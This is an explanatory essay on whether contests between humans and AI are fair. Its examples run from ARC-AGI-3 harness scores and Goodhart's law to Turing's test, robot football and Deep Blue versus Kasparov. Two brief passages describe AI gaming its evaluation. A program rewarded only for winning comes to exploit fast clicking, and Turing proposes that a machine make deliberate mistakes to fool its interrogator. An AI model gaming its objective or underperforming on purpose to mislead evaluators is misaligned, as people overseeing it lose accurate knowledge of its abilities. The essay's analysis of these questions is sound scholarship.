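# Fair play in contests between humans and AI: how information and interface advantages affect claims of superhuman performance

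## What it means to say a system beat humans

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3 for testing AI systems, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under two setups. The model scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the higher figure.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, meaning a fixed task with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems with one another or with people. Games have served as benchmarks since the early days of AI. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in 1997. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and in 2019 a team of OpenAI agents beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues,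 2019) reviewed what researchers and journalists had written about these matches, and found that praise for the machine was often accompanied by arguments about whether the contest had been fair and what a win at one game showed.

### The parts of the claim

"The system beat humans" is shorthand for a statement with six parts, and a dispute can start over any of them. Here is how ARC-AGI-3 fills them in:

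- Which system. Astra did not play alone. It played inside a harness, the software around a model that decides what it sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. The two scores come from two harnesses.
- Which people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. For each level it took the median number of actions among the players who finished.
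- Which task. The games are turn-based and unfamiliar, and they come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the aim.
- Under what conditions. This covers what each side could see, know, remember and do.
- By what score. The score depends on how many actions a player needs. That number is a proxy, the quantity actually measured, standing in for the quality one wants to know about (here, how efficiently a player learns something new).
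- What follows. One reader may conclude that Astra is good at these games, another that it learns as well as a person does at anything.

The full claim is that Astra, in the harness that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next, used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. That is a strong result, but much narrower than "AI now learns faster than people". The choice of people also matters. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public games, so a system could beat the average tester without matching the human baseline.

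Conditions are the part that readers most often skip, and changing them can reverse the verdict while everything else stays put. Take an invented game. Each round hides a key somewhere on a map three screens wide, and the first player to click on it wins. The person scrolls, looks, moves the mouse and clicks, which takes 6 seconds on average. The program's time depends on what its designers give it:

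| What the program receives | Clicks at once (0.1 s) | Moves a cursor at human speed (2 s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A list of every object on the map (no search needed) | 0.1 s: program wins | 2 s: program wins |
| The same screen as the person (5 s to scroll and look) | 5.1 s: program wins | 7 s: person wins |

The list gives the program an information advantage, meaning access to facts about the task, the opponent or the answers that the human side lacks or can get only by spending time or resources. The instant click is an interface advantage, a way of perceiving or acting that is faster, more precise or less laborious than the one people must use. (Canaan and colleagues make finer distinctions, with seven kinds of fairness.) The program still wins when only one of these advantages is removed, but loses when both are. An experimenter who removed them one at a time would correctly report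 that the program can win without the list and can win without the instant click. A reader could easily, but wrongly, conclude that neither advantage contributed to the win.

### Goodhart's law

Economists ran into the trouble with proxies before AI researchers did. In the early 1970s, central banks began trying to control inflation by controlling the money supply. Each bank targeted the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had picked. The British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". His paper, about Britain's unhappy experience after a change of monetary policy in 1971, was reprinted as Goodhart (1984),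 *Problems of Monetary Management*. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), reposted on a central-banking blog, Goodhart calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" with some limited observation behind it and no deeper analysis.

The best-known wording of the law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Strathern (1997), *‘Improving ratings’*, is about the auditing of British universities. Goodhart's account adds that authorities that have set a target want to show that they met it, so they may change their own behaviour, or overlook someone else's manipulation, to claim a success. This point also applies well to AI companies.

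Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separated four of the mechanisms the law covers: regressional, causal, adversarial and extremal. They imagine someone who cares about a goal but can observe only a proxy for it, and who keeps whatever scores above a cutoff on that proxy. In a contest with people, the goal is to find the systems that really are more able, and the proxy is the lead over the human side. The person applying the cutoff might be a developer deciding which result to publish, or a reader who hears only about the systems that won.

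The regressional variant needs no mistake and no bad faith. If the proxy equals the goal plus noise, then anyone who picks high scores picks up noise along with quality. Write a system's observed lead over people as u = s + a, where s comes from skill and a comes from advantages in the conditions. Suppose that s and a are independent, and that both follow normal distributions with mean zero. The expected skill behind a lead of u is then

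E[s | u] = u × var(s) / (var(s) + var(a))

The fraction is the share of the variation in leads that comes from skill. If skill and advantage vary equally, the fraction is one half, and a lead of 2 suggests a skill of 1. If advantages vary three times as much as skill, the same lead suggests a skill of 0.5. If stricter conditions cut the variance of the advantages to a quarter of the variance of skill, the lead suggests a skill of 1.6. A lead is better evidence of which side is more skilled than of how large the difference is. With both variances equal to 1, a system with a lead of 2 still has about a 92% chance of being more skilled than the people it played.

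*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, presents this as the easiest variant to beat ("just use Bayes"). The formula does use Bayes, but its inputs are hard to obtain. Setting the mean of the advantages to zero assumes that conditions favour the person as often as the machine. If they favour the machine by 2 on average, one has to subtract 2 from the lead before multiplying, so a lead of 2 gives an expected skill of zero.

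Assuming a normal distribution also understates the problem. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the severity of the law depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. In the weak form of the law, pushing the measure higher is useless for the goal, and in the strong form it does harm. In the example above, a larger lead can be weaker evidence of skill if both variances are 1 in most contests but the advantage has a standard deviation of 10 in one contest out of twenty, perhaps because one side has seen the answers. A lead of 2 still suggests a skill of about 0.98, but a lead of 6 suggests only about 0.12, because a lead that large almost always comes from one of those rare contests.

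In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, someone raises a score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains students in test-taking, which weakens the correlation between their scores on two tests. Similarly, human players of fast strategy games tend to have both quick hands and good judgment, since long practice improves both. A developer can give a program speed directly, so it can win more games without gaining any judgment.

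The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law requires a second party with its own aims. The maker of a benchmark wants to learn what systems can do. A company that enters its model may mostly want a high score to advertise, and it knows the scoring rule beforehand. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this to the possibly untrue story of a British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. A company does roughly the same when it trains its model on imitations of a test and gets a model that is good at little else.

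The extremal variant of Goodhart's law matters most when people play machines. In this variant, the proxy tracked the goal wherever anyone had checked, but selection then leads to cases where the relationship is different. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low above the speeds they were designed for, so the link between the reading and the damage holds in ordinary weather but fails in a storm.

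People interpret scores on games and tests mostly through their experience with other people. A person who plays Go at champion level can be expected to play decently on a smaller board, or to lose on purpose if asked. Canaan and colleagues, drawing on the roboticist Rodney Brooks, describe how readily people extend this expectation to machines and infer competence from performance. They point out that most game-playing techniques in 2019 could not make such transfers without further training. The problem can arise even when the machine's score is not extreme. A program that scores at the human median is still a different kind of player from the people around the median, and may not share their other usual traits. The regressional correction does not help, because its variances would come from a human population, to which the program does not belong. *Embedded Agency* compares the step from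 the regressional to the extremal case to the step from interpolation to extrapolation, and describes the extremal case as harder to anticipate.

A high score may still reflect the ability a benchmark was meant to measure. ARC Prize read the notes that Astra kept while playing and found compact records of objects, rules and unfinished plans, which looks much like the ability the games were meant to detect. Before the benchmark's launch, ARC Prize had also expected that machines would keep needing more actions than people even in games they could solve, but Astra did not. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models, welcomed the notes as a sign of symbolic world models. He adds in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that nobody yet knows how robust the capability is. Results on altered games or quite different tasks might help answer that, but a higher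 score on the same games would not.

### Three complaints

Critics of an AI system's win over humans tend to conflate three objections that each require different evidence: that the comparison was unequal, that someone gamed the score, and that the conclusion was too broad.

One objection to a claim that a system beat humans is that the two were tested under unequal conditions. ARC Prize itself raised this objection about some further runs in which Astra could write and execute its own code. Its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so it advised reading those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Comparisons between machines can be unequal too. OpenAI's announcement listed Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for its older model GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two figures came from different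 harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

Gaming concerns how someone obtained a score. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that several figures had changed after publication. Astra's rate on a test of false statements went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The score of a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on a hard mathematics benchmark fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the model version, software and run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, whom TNW cites, use "benchmaxxing" to mean re-running evaluations under different conditions until the number improves.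 Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI took a milder view, saying that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch.

The changes alone do not show which of these happened. Some were reversed, and a couple raised Anthropic's scores. To establish gaming, one would need to know whether OpenAI kept or dropped runs based on their results. It openly did so in one respect. It reported the highest score across effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts, and disclosed this in a note under its tables. This made little difference on ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 98.6% at the highest effort setting and 99.9% at the best-scoring one, so reporting the best score added 1.3 points, compared with a gap of about 37 points between the harnesses.

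The third complaint, about breadth, can apply even when nobody disputes the score. Marcus calls success on ARC-AGI "great and impressive" but not proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and expects plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize largely agrees. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Canaan and colleagues go further and hold that no win at a single game can establish human-level intelligence. Making the match more equal would not answer this complaint. A Go program could beat a champion under conditions that both sides accept and still be unable to play on a board of another size. An unequal match can still support a modest conclusion, for instance that a program with a full list of objects finds keys faster than a person with a mouse.

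Goodhart's law applies to an unequal comparison only when someone chose the conditions because they raise the score, or when the system has come to exploit them for that reason. Otherwise the comparison may still be poor, but Goodhart's law isn't the reason. AlphaGo had a person to place its stones on the board. Nobody arranged this difference in interface in order to win, and a robot arm would not have improved the play. A research group that gives its program a list of objects because it has no good vision software has made a weak comparison with people, and can say so. If the group tries ten input formats and publishes the one that wins, the published lead includes an advantage that the group selected for.

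A program that learns by trial and error, with winning as its only reward, will come to rely on whatever fast clicking the interface allows, even if no one intends it to, because a win by clicking earns the same reward as a win by planning.

A useful test is whether the developer would have kept the same conditions if they had lowered the score. For ARC-AGI-3 the answer seems mixed. OpenAI defends its harness settings as the ones it uses in its own products, and says they do not specifically target the benchmark. That defense would apply even if the settings had lowered the score. But OpenAI looked for the settings because an earlier model had done puzzlingly badly, and it found that they tripled the result. Companies probably look harder for faults when a score is disappointing than when it is good. This would push published scores upward even if every correction were right.

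## What makes a contest between a person and a machine fair

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a contest. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, whom he knows only as X and Y. He has to work out which is the man, while the man tries to mislead him and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

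Turing had the competitors in his imitation game type their answers to make the contest fair. He wanted "a fairly sharp line" between people's physical and intellectual capacities, so the interrogator could not see, touch or hear the competitors. A machine should not lose because it cannot "shine in beauty competitions", nor a man because he is slower than an aeroplane. The competitors could boast about their charm or strength, but the interrogator could not ask for a demonstration.

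Typed answers could still reveal a machine's speed at arithmetic, which would help it in an arithmetic contest but give it away in Turing's game unless it hid the ability. Turing expected critics to object that the interrogator could unmask the machine by setting it sums. He replied that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. In one of his sample exchanges, the respondent takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and gives an answer that is too low by 100.

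Turing admitted that the imitation game was weighted against the machine. A man who tried to pass for a machine would also do badly, and a machine might do something that should count as thinking but is very different from what people do. He called this objection very strong, but said it need not worry anyone if a machine can play the game well anyway. Success means more because the conditions make it harder, but a machine that fails might still think.

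Turing also discussed telepathy, for which he found the evidence "overwhelming". In his example, the interrogator holds up playing cards and asks for their suits. A telepathic man might get 130 out of 400 right, and a machine that guesses might get 104. Turing compared the situation to a competitor listening with an ear to the wall, and proposed putting the competitors in a "telepathy-proof room". The example is dated, but the reasoning still applies to information advantages in general. Organizers should look for any channel that only one side can use, and close it if it has nothing to do with what the contest is meant to test.

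### What the rules leave out

Turing could write rules to suit his question because he was inventing the game. Chess, Go and football already had rules, which define those games but may not settle whether a contest with a machine is fair. The philosopher John Rawls argued in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955) that some rules define an activity instead of regulating one that already exists. Without the rules of baseball, a person could still swing a piece of wood but could not strike out or steal a base. Bernard Suits defined games along similar lines in *The Grasshopper* (1978). His short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could get the ball into the hole by carrying it there, but accepts the rule against this because golf would not exist without it.

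On this view, someone who carries the ball to the hole has not won, since they were not playing golf. Players can care more about the obstacles than about efficiency. Parry and Martínková, writing about technology in sport, mention real tennis, an old form of tennis whose players keep the heavy balls, slack net and irregular court because they enjoy the challenge.

A machine has won at a game only if it faced the obstacles that make up the game. Rulebooks written for people leave out many of these obstacles because human bodies and brains already impose them. This is a problem for RoboCup, an annual robotics competition whose long-term goal is for fully autonomous humanoid robots to beat the World Cup winners by the middle of the century under the official rules of FIFA, football's governing body. Rossi, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *The human in the loop* that these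 rules do not restrict a player's size or shape. A team could field a goalkeeper as large as the goal, or a robot that loads the ball into a cannon and fires it into the corner, but winning this way would not be very impressive.

In *The Essence of Soccer, Can Robots Play Too?*, Stone, Quinlan and Hester (2010) asked what a match between humans and robots would have to preserve to remain football. According to Rossi and colleagues' summary, they proposed a set of fairness constraints, meaning limits placed on one side to make the comparison more equal. The robots must not be too fast, too strong or too precise to count as human-like. Robot teammates must differ somewhat in ability and may communicate only through sounds that people can hear. Their coach has about the same powers as a human coach. According to Canaan and colleagues, if robots won under these constraints, most people would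 agree that they had won at football rather than at a similar-looking game.

This standard depends on people agreeing about what is essential to a game, and they may not. Rossi and colleagues ask, without settling the matter, whether it is still football if one player runs twice as fast as everyone else, or if a single program controls the whole team. Even RoboCup's leagues differ. The rules in RoboCup's *Middle Size Robot League* (2016) are meant to avoid constraining how teams design their robots, and players in that league roll on wheels and map the field with lasers. The Humanoid League requires human-like movement and senses. Both approaches seem reasonable, since robots that only play other robots do not need to resemble people.

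Which skills are essential to a game also depends on who is comparing the players. A person placed AlphaGo's stones, which did not matter for a comparison of skill at Go. But in Nautilus' *The Unexpected Humanity of Robot Soccer*, Manuela Veloso, a roboticist who co-founded RoboCup, describes how hard it would be for a robot to recognize any chess set in any light and put each piece on the right square. To a roboticist, those tasks are a large part of playing chess.

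### Seven kinds of fairness

Rossi and colleagues consider chess and Go fairly simple cases because the computer could use any means to choose its next move, and if it won, it was the better player. Canaan and colleagues think board games raise questions of fairness too. They start from the common view that a contest is unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. For example, chess would be unfair if players who could lift more weight got better pieces, but strength is a fair advantage in weightlifting. They list seven dimensions on which a person and a machine can differ.

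| Dimension | What it compares | Example | Side it usually favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | What each side perceives | A program receives the health of every visible unit, while a person has to click on each one | Machine |
| Output | Available actions, and their speed and precision | A program names a target, while a person has to move a mouse to it | Machine |
| Experience | Time spent on this game and related ones | A program plays itself more often than any person could play in a lifetime | Machine, for the game itself |
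| Knowledge | Access to what others have worked out about the game | A chess program looks up openings, while tournament rules keep books away from people | Machine |
| Compute | Computing power | A program examines millions of positions while a person examines a few | Machine |
| Psychological | Exposure to fear, fatigue and other such states | A person tires during a long match | Machine |
| Common-sense | General knowledge that helps in the game | A person knows that coins are desirable and dragons dangerous | Person, at least in 2019 |

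Canaan and colleagues describe each dimension as a continuum, and making the two sides look equal on one of them may do little to make the contest fair. Unequal input is usually addressed by giving the program the same screen as the person, but this doesn't make their vision equal. The human eye has a blind spot and sees poorly at the edges, and a program that works from pixels can still judge much more accurately whether an enemy is within range of a spell. In 2019 people had a large advantage that partly offset this, because they could recognize a coin, a spider and a fire and guess what to do about each. Canaan and colleagues called building such knowledge into a vision system an unsolved problem. That advantage has since shrunk a great deal, because current models that handle both images and text recognize such things easily.

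Compute is especially hard to compare. Canaan and colleagues consider energy, neurons, storage, positions examined and money, and none of these makes the comparison easy. Energy is the most natural choice, but the total depends on what is counted. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses roughly 0.08 kilowatt-hours in a four-hour game. Ten years of study at three hours a day adds about 220 kilowatt-hours, more than 2,700 times as much. A program's total likewise depends on whether its training is included.

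Human sports regulate input and output directly, by separating competitors by weight or disability and banning certain drugs. Differences on the other five dimensions usually count as part of a player's skill. Chess fans praise a grandmaster for knowing more openings, calculating further ahead or keeping calm under pressure, but they may complain that a computer with the same advantages is unfair. After playing Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov pointed to fear and the need for rest. Ke Jie, a leading Go player who lost to AlphaGo, said that psychological factors may be "the weakest part of human beings".

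There are some reasons to credit a grandmaster but not a program for staying calm and knowing many openings, though this looks like a double standard. A calm grandmaster has learned to control nerves that could have ruined the game, while a program has no nerves. Knowing many openings is evidence of a person's years of study and good memory, which would help them with much else, but it isn't evidence of either in a program that came with a database. These reasons concern what else one can infer from the program's win, and don't show that it plays worse chess.

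### Why complete fairness is out of reach

Canaan and colleagues argue that no contest can be completely fair unless the machine is more or less a person. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. A contest is completely fair only if the two sides match on every dimension.
2. To match on input and output, the machine needs human senses and human limbs.
3. To match on psychology and compute, it needs to tire and worry as people do, and to think with about the same resources.
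4. To match on experience, knowledge and common sense, it needs a human past, including school.
5. A system with all of these would be essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human.
6. Game-playing programs are nothing like this, so their contests with people are never completely fair.

Most of this seems right, but the demand for a match on every dimension is too strong. Two human players never meet it either, since they differ in eyesight, schooling, nerves and practice. It also goes well beyond the definition of unfairness that Canaan and colleagues started from, which covers only circumstances that *substantially* favour one side and *should not* affect the game. The blind spot in the eye makes no substantial difference to chess, and depth of calculation arguably should affect who wins. The argument therefore shows that complete equality is impossible, but not that every contest is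 unfair in the ordinary sense. A perfectly matched machine would also be a poor test subject, because its victory would reveal no more about machines than one person's victory over another does.

Canaan and colleagues argue that comparisons between humans and AI can be informative even if they are never perfectly fair. They observe that after a program reaches a milestone, researchers usually go on to make it less dependent on human expertise, huge amounts of practice or very fast reactions. They add that an advantage that seems unfair in a game may be just what people want from a machine in practical use. These are good reasons to value the research, but they don't show that people can learn much from the comparison itself.

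A better reason is that an imbalance undermines a result most when nobody knows its direction or size. If a program gives its opponent a knight at the start and still wins, the imbalance makes the win more convincing. If the imbalance favours the winner, researchers can try to measure its effect and allow for it, as with the leads in the last section. They often use an ablation, a rerun that removes one component or advantage to see how much it contributed. Ablations can mislead, as in the key-finding game, but they are far more informative than arguing about whether the match was fair.

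Another way to make a contest more equal is to give the person the machine's tools. A chess program looks up openings and tries out moves internally, so the person could have an openings book and a spare board. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that an external resource can be part of someone's mind if it does the job that an internal one would do. Canaan and colleagues draw on this to suggest that it makes little difference to a player's abilities whether a resource is inside or outside the head. But then it is hard to justify allowing the person notes but not a chess program. In the extreme case, the person plays whatever moves the opponent's own algorithm recommends, so the program is effectively playing itself instead of a human.

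Taking tools away from the machine leads to a similar problem. Canaan and colleagues compare this problem to the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers messages in Chinese by following written instructions, without understanding the language. One could describe any technique in a program as following written instructions, so critics could disallow one technique after another as "mere calculations" until no win by a machine counted.

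Both arguments show that the line is hard to draw, but some cases fall clearly on one side or the other. A person who uses a notebook still chooses the moves, while a person who copies a chess program does not. How much help to allow depends on the claim being tested. An organizer who wants to learn who calculates better unaided should keep programs away from the human player, but one who wants to learn whether a model could replace a company's analysts should let the analysts use the software they have at work.

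### Equal eyes and hands

In *When Are We Done with Games?* (2019), Niels Justesen and colleagues propose a "black box" approach to fairness, which considers only whether the competitors are on equal terms in perception and movement. In the terms of Canaan and colleagues, input and output have to match, and everything inside the box counts as the player's own ability.

This standard is practical because an organizer can measure how long a program takes to react but has no good way to compare neurons with processors. It also removes the double standard by treating machines roughly as sports already treat people. It isn't especially lenient. Justesen and colleagues, who also compared the competitions with those between people, concluded in 2019 that AI had not yet mastered Dota 2 or StarCraft II, because systems such as OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had beaten top professionals only in restricted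 versions of the games and limited competition formats.

Even under the black-box standard, two players who see exactly the same thing can be doing different tasks. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, an essay on claims of this kind, describes a program that successfully identified malignant skin cancers in photographs. One important cue was whether the photograph contained a ruler, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. Such a program could compete with dermatologists on identical photographs and satisfy the black-box standard, but its score would be weak evidence of how well it would diagnose patients.

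### Performance and competence

Psychologists have long dealt with a similar problem when they compare adults with infants or other animals. They distinguish competence, the knowledge a creature has, from performance, the behaviour it shows when tested, a distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965. For example, a native speaker of English who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows that the past tense of "swim" is "swam" but has made a slip.

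Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to AI. Chaz Firestone, a psychologist, was mainly interested in whether machines see as people do and how to interpret their strange mistakes, so the unfairness that worried him often put the machine at a disadvantage. He compares this to babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity. When experimenters show them an object floating without support, they stare at it for longer, which suggests that they expected it to fall. They had the knowledge but lacked the motor control to show it.

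A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but this might just be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, so the vocal tract explanation looks much weaker.

Firestone calls comparisons that make such allowances "species-fair" and gives three ways to achieve them. One is to give machines human limits. Researchers can alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that people notice nothing, yet a vision program labels it a dog. But when another team designed alterations to fool programs that received images through a simulated human retina, people who saw the altered cat briefly also tended to see a dog. At least part of the original difference between people and the program therefore came from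 the eye, rather than from how the brain processes the image.

Experimenters can also give people the same limits as a machine. Some vision programs confidently label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a "crossword puzzle". These programs have to choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas people can say that they see some grey bars on a swirling background. When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from such a list, the participants agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.

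The remaining option is to give each side different materials, as psychologists do when they reward rats with water and children with stickers. Rewarding both with dollars would treat them equally but make the experiment useless. Using different materials goes against the usual idea of a fair contest, in which both sides get the same task.

Firestone asks whether two systems share the same underlying abilities, which is a different question from who wins. The score is usually enough to establish that a program beat a person, which is a claim about performance. A claim that the program understands the game better is about competence, and a win due to faster clicking does not support it. A poor score can also understate a system's competence if the test kept it from using what it knows. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) bases fair tests of language models on this distinction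 between performance and competence. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against measuring machines by an inflated idea of what people can do, a further bias that he calls "anthropofabulation."

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, turned similar concerns into a checklist. Researchers should:

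- try to isolate the property they are interested in;
- align the conditions for both sides;
- avoid assuming that a mechanism that can solve a task is the only one that can;
- test whether the finding holds in other settings;
- resist treating the human way of doing things as the reference point.

One of their examples is a 2016 study in which Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred photographs step by step until most people could not identify the object. At some point a slight further reduction made recognition drop sharply. If 90% of people recognize one fragment and 20% recognize the next smaller one, the "recognition gap" is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for vision programs on the same fragments. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision relies on features and processes that the programs lacked. Fortune (2016) reported that people were "still much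 better than machines" at the task, but added that the study was not meant to measure man against machine.

Both sides saw the same fragments, but the experimenters had selected them by finding where human recognition failed. Funke and colleagues repeated the search with a neural network in place of people. They started with a whole picture and repeatedly cropped it or lowered its resolution, keeping whichever version the network recognized best. They stopped when the network gave the right answer a probability below 0.5 for every smaller version. On fragments chosen this way, the network's average gap was 0.99.

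This is good evidence against the claim that machines have no such sudden drop. The search guaranteed only that the probability would cross 0.5, and a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 would have done that. But the result does not show that the drop is sharper in machines than in people. The human figure is a difference between shares of people, while the machine figure is a change in one network's confidence, and networks are often overconfident. The network was also newer than the programs in the 2016 study, so the choice of fragments was not the only thing that changed. When a machine-based search selected the fragments in a separate study that Funke and colleagues cite, people had the small gap and the network had a fairly large one.

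Funke and colleagues also describe a case in which a neural network outscored people at telling closed outlines from open ones among distracting lines. People were right 88% of the time and the network 99.95%. But when the experimenters changed the width or colour of the lines, the network's accuracy dropped almost to chance. People did as well with white lines as with black ones. The network did outperform people on the original images, but it had not learned to recognize closed outlines in general.

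Whether a comparison is fair can depend on how much of a competitor's past experience is counted. Firestone's example of a difference that remains under a species-fair test is judging whether two shapes are the same. Nine networks performed at or barely above chance. The best network failed to learn one problem from a million examples, though people learn it from six. Funke and colleagues then took a larger network that had already learned to classify ordinary photographs, trained it on 28,000 examples, and got high accuracy on all the same-or-different problems in the test. Firestone, who cites an earlier version of their work, considers this approach inefficient, and it did use far more examples than the six people need. Funke and colleagues reply that people come to the test after a lifetime of looking at things, so the six examples are only the last part of their training.

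## Knowing the opponent or the answers in advance

People bring a lifetime of experience to any test, and nobody calls that cheating. Objections begin when preparation is more specific to the contest, such as when a chess player studies one opponent's past games as well as the game in general, or when a student sees the exam paper in advance.

General study is open to everyone and is usually part of the skill a contest rewards, though it can spoil a test of how well someone handles the unfamiliar. Studying an opponent is also normal among people, but it gives one side an advantage if only that player has records to study. Seeing the exam paper in advance defeats the purpose of almost any test, because the score then reflects memory of the answers. Exam boards lock up their papers and watch the candidates because people can cheat this way too.

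### Deep Blue's preparation and Kasparov's

Deep Blue had a great deal of general chess knowledge for the 1997 match. Its opening book recommended moves for a few thousand early positions. IBM's team had also extracted an "extended book" from 700,000 grandmaster games. It covered several million positions from roughly the first 30 moves of those games, and rated each move by how often, how recently and how successfully people had played it, and by how strong those players were. A highly rated move could receive a bonus of up to half a pawn when the machine compared its options, and if the bonus was unusually large, the machine played the move without calculating. Canaan and colleagues note that it also had a database of endgames.

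In game 2, the first that Deep Blue won, the opening book supplied nine moves and the extended book supplied the next eight, so the machine played 17 of its 45 moves without calculation. Human grandmasters do much the same from memory, and Kasparov knew opening theory better than almost anyone. In the 1996 match, a configuration error provided a rough ablation by leaving Deep Blue without its opening book for one game. The extended book still kept it on accepted lines up to move 13 and gave it a respectable position. One source of opening knowledge was standing in for the other, much like the two advantages in the key-finding game, so this doesn't show that the machine could do without opening knowledge.

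IBM's team also prepared specifically for Kasparov. Canaan and colleagues quote the team's later account, which says they worked hardest on the openings they expected him to play. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, Murray Campbell, one of the designers, described how grandmasters, especially Joel Benjamin, helped choose openings for the machine and played against it to find its weaknesses. Anyone could look up Kasparov's games, and after winning in 1996 he visited IBM's laboratory and shared his impressions of the match. He told Doggers, in *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*, that he was sure the team had used some of his advice.

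Kasparov had much less to study. He had insisted on access to Deep Blue's games, but the contract covered only games from official competitions, and there were none. He had the six games from 1996, but IBM had since roughly doubled the machine's speed and built more chess knowledge into its chips. A smaller version, Deep Blue Junior, had played exhibition games around the country. Otherwise, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, the team had prepared in secret and outsiders knew very little about the new machine.

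A challenger for a human world title normally has years of published games, so Kasparov's complaint seems reasonable. He also blamed himself, writing "I accepted the conditions" in *IBM OWES MANKIND A REMATCH*, a magazine essay published shortly after the match. For a rematch, he wanted the logs of ten games that Deep Blue had played against a neutral opponent with his representative present. IBM declined to play again, and Campbell said the team had achieved its goal and wanted to move on.

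The missing records may have cost Kasparov the last game. Without games to study, his team had to guess how Deep Blue would play. Malcolm Pein, a chess master who bought a program called ChessGenius for the team, told Doggers they were convinced that Deep Blue took its opening moves from that program. In game 6, with the match tied, Kasparov chose a risky seventh move that let Deep Blue sacrifice a knight for a strong attack. He recalled seeing a program retreat the knight in that position, and said he believed the machine "would never take". Deep Blue made the sacrifice, and Kasparov resigned after move 19. A draw would have tied the match 3–3. But Kasparov also says that he was exhausted, needed another rest day and still doesn't understand why he played the move, so better records might not have saved him.

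The designers later stated that "none of the Kasparov-specific preparation arose in the 1997 match". This answers the suspicion that Deep Blue won by playing replies that grandmasters had prepared for Kasparov, but it has no bearing on his complaint about what he had been unable to study. It is also hard to see how the statement could cover the sparring, since fixing any weakness the grandmasters found would have affected the machine's play in every game.

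Preparation can also help without being used in a game, if it scares an opponent away from his best openings. Kasparov avoided his usual play in several games, and he began game 3 with a rare move, hoping to get the machine out of its opening book. The results don't fit very well with the idea that avoiding his usual play hurt him. Kasparov told Doggers that he lost only the two games in which he played a "normal" opening. In the other four he won once and drew three times.

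The designers' statement is also disputed for game 6. Cape Argus (2024) quotes Miguel Illescas, a Spanish grandmaster on IBM's team, as saying that they had told the machine that morning to sacrifice the knight if Kasparov played the risky move. That would mean the team had anticipated his choice. But Benjamin and Feng-hsiung Hsu, the machine's main developer, said the sacrifice had been in the opening book for weeks, and Illescas later told Doggers that Benjamin knew better. Kasparov remains suspicious because he had never played this line before and sees no reason why anyone would have analysed it to prepare for him.

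Benjamin's version seems more likely to me than a lucky guess on the morning of the game would be.

The sacrifice was well known, and the grandmaster Efim Geller had played it about a decade earlier, so an ordinary opening book could easily have included it. If the machine's book included it for that reason, general opening knowledge decided the game. Kasparov also had this knowledge and gambled that the machine did not.

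The match therefore shows that Deep Blue could beat the world champion over six games when he knew little about the machine. It is weaker evidence about who would have won if each side had studied the other. Campbell had thought a draw was the most likely result.

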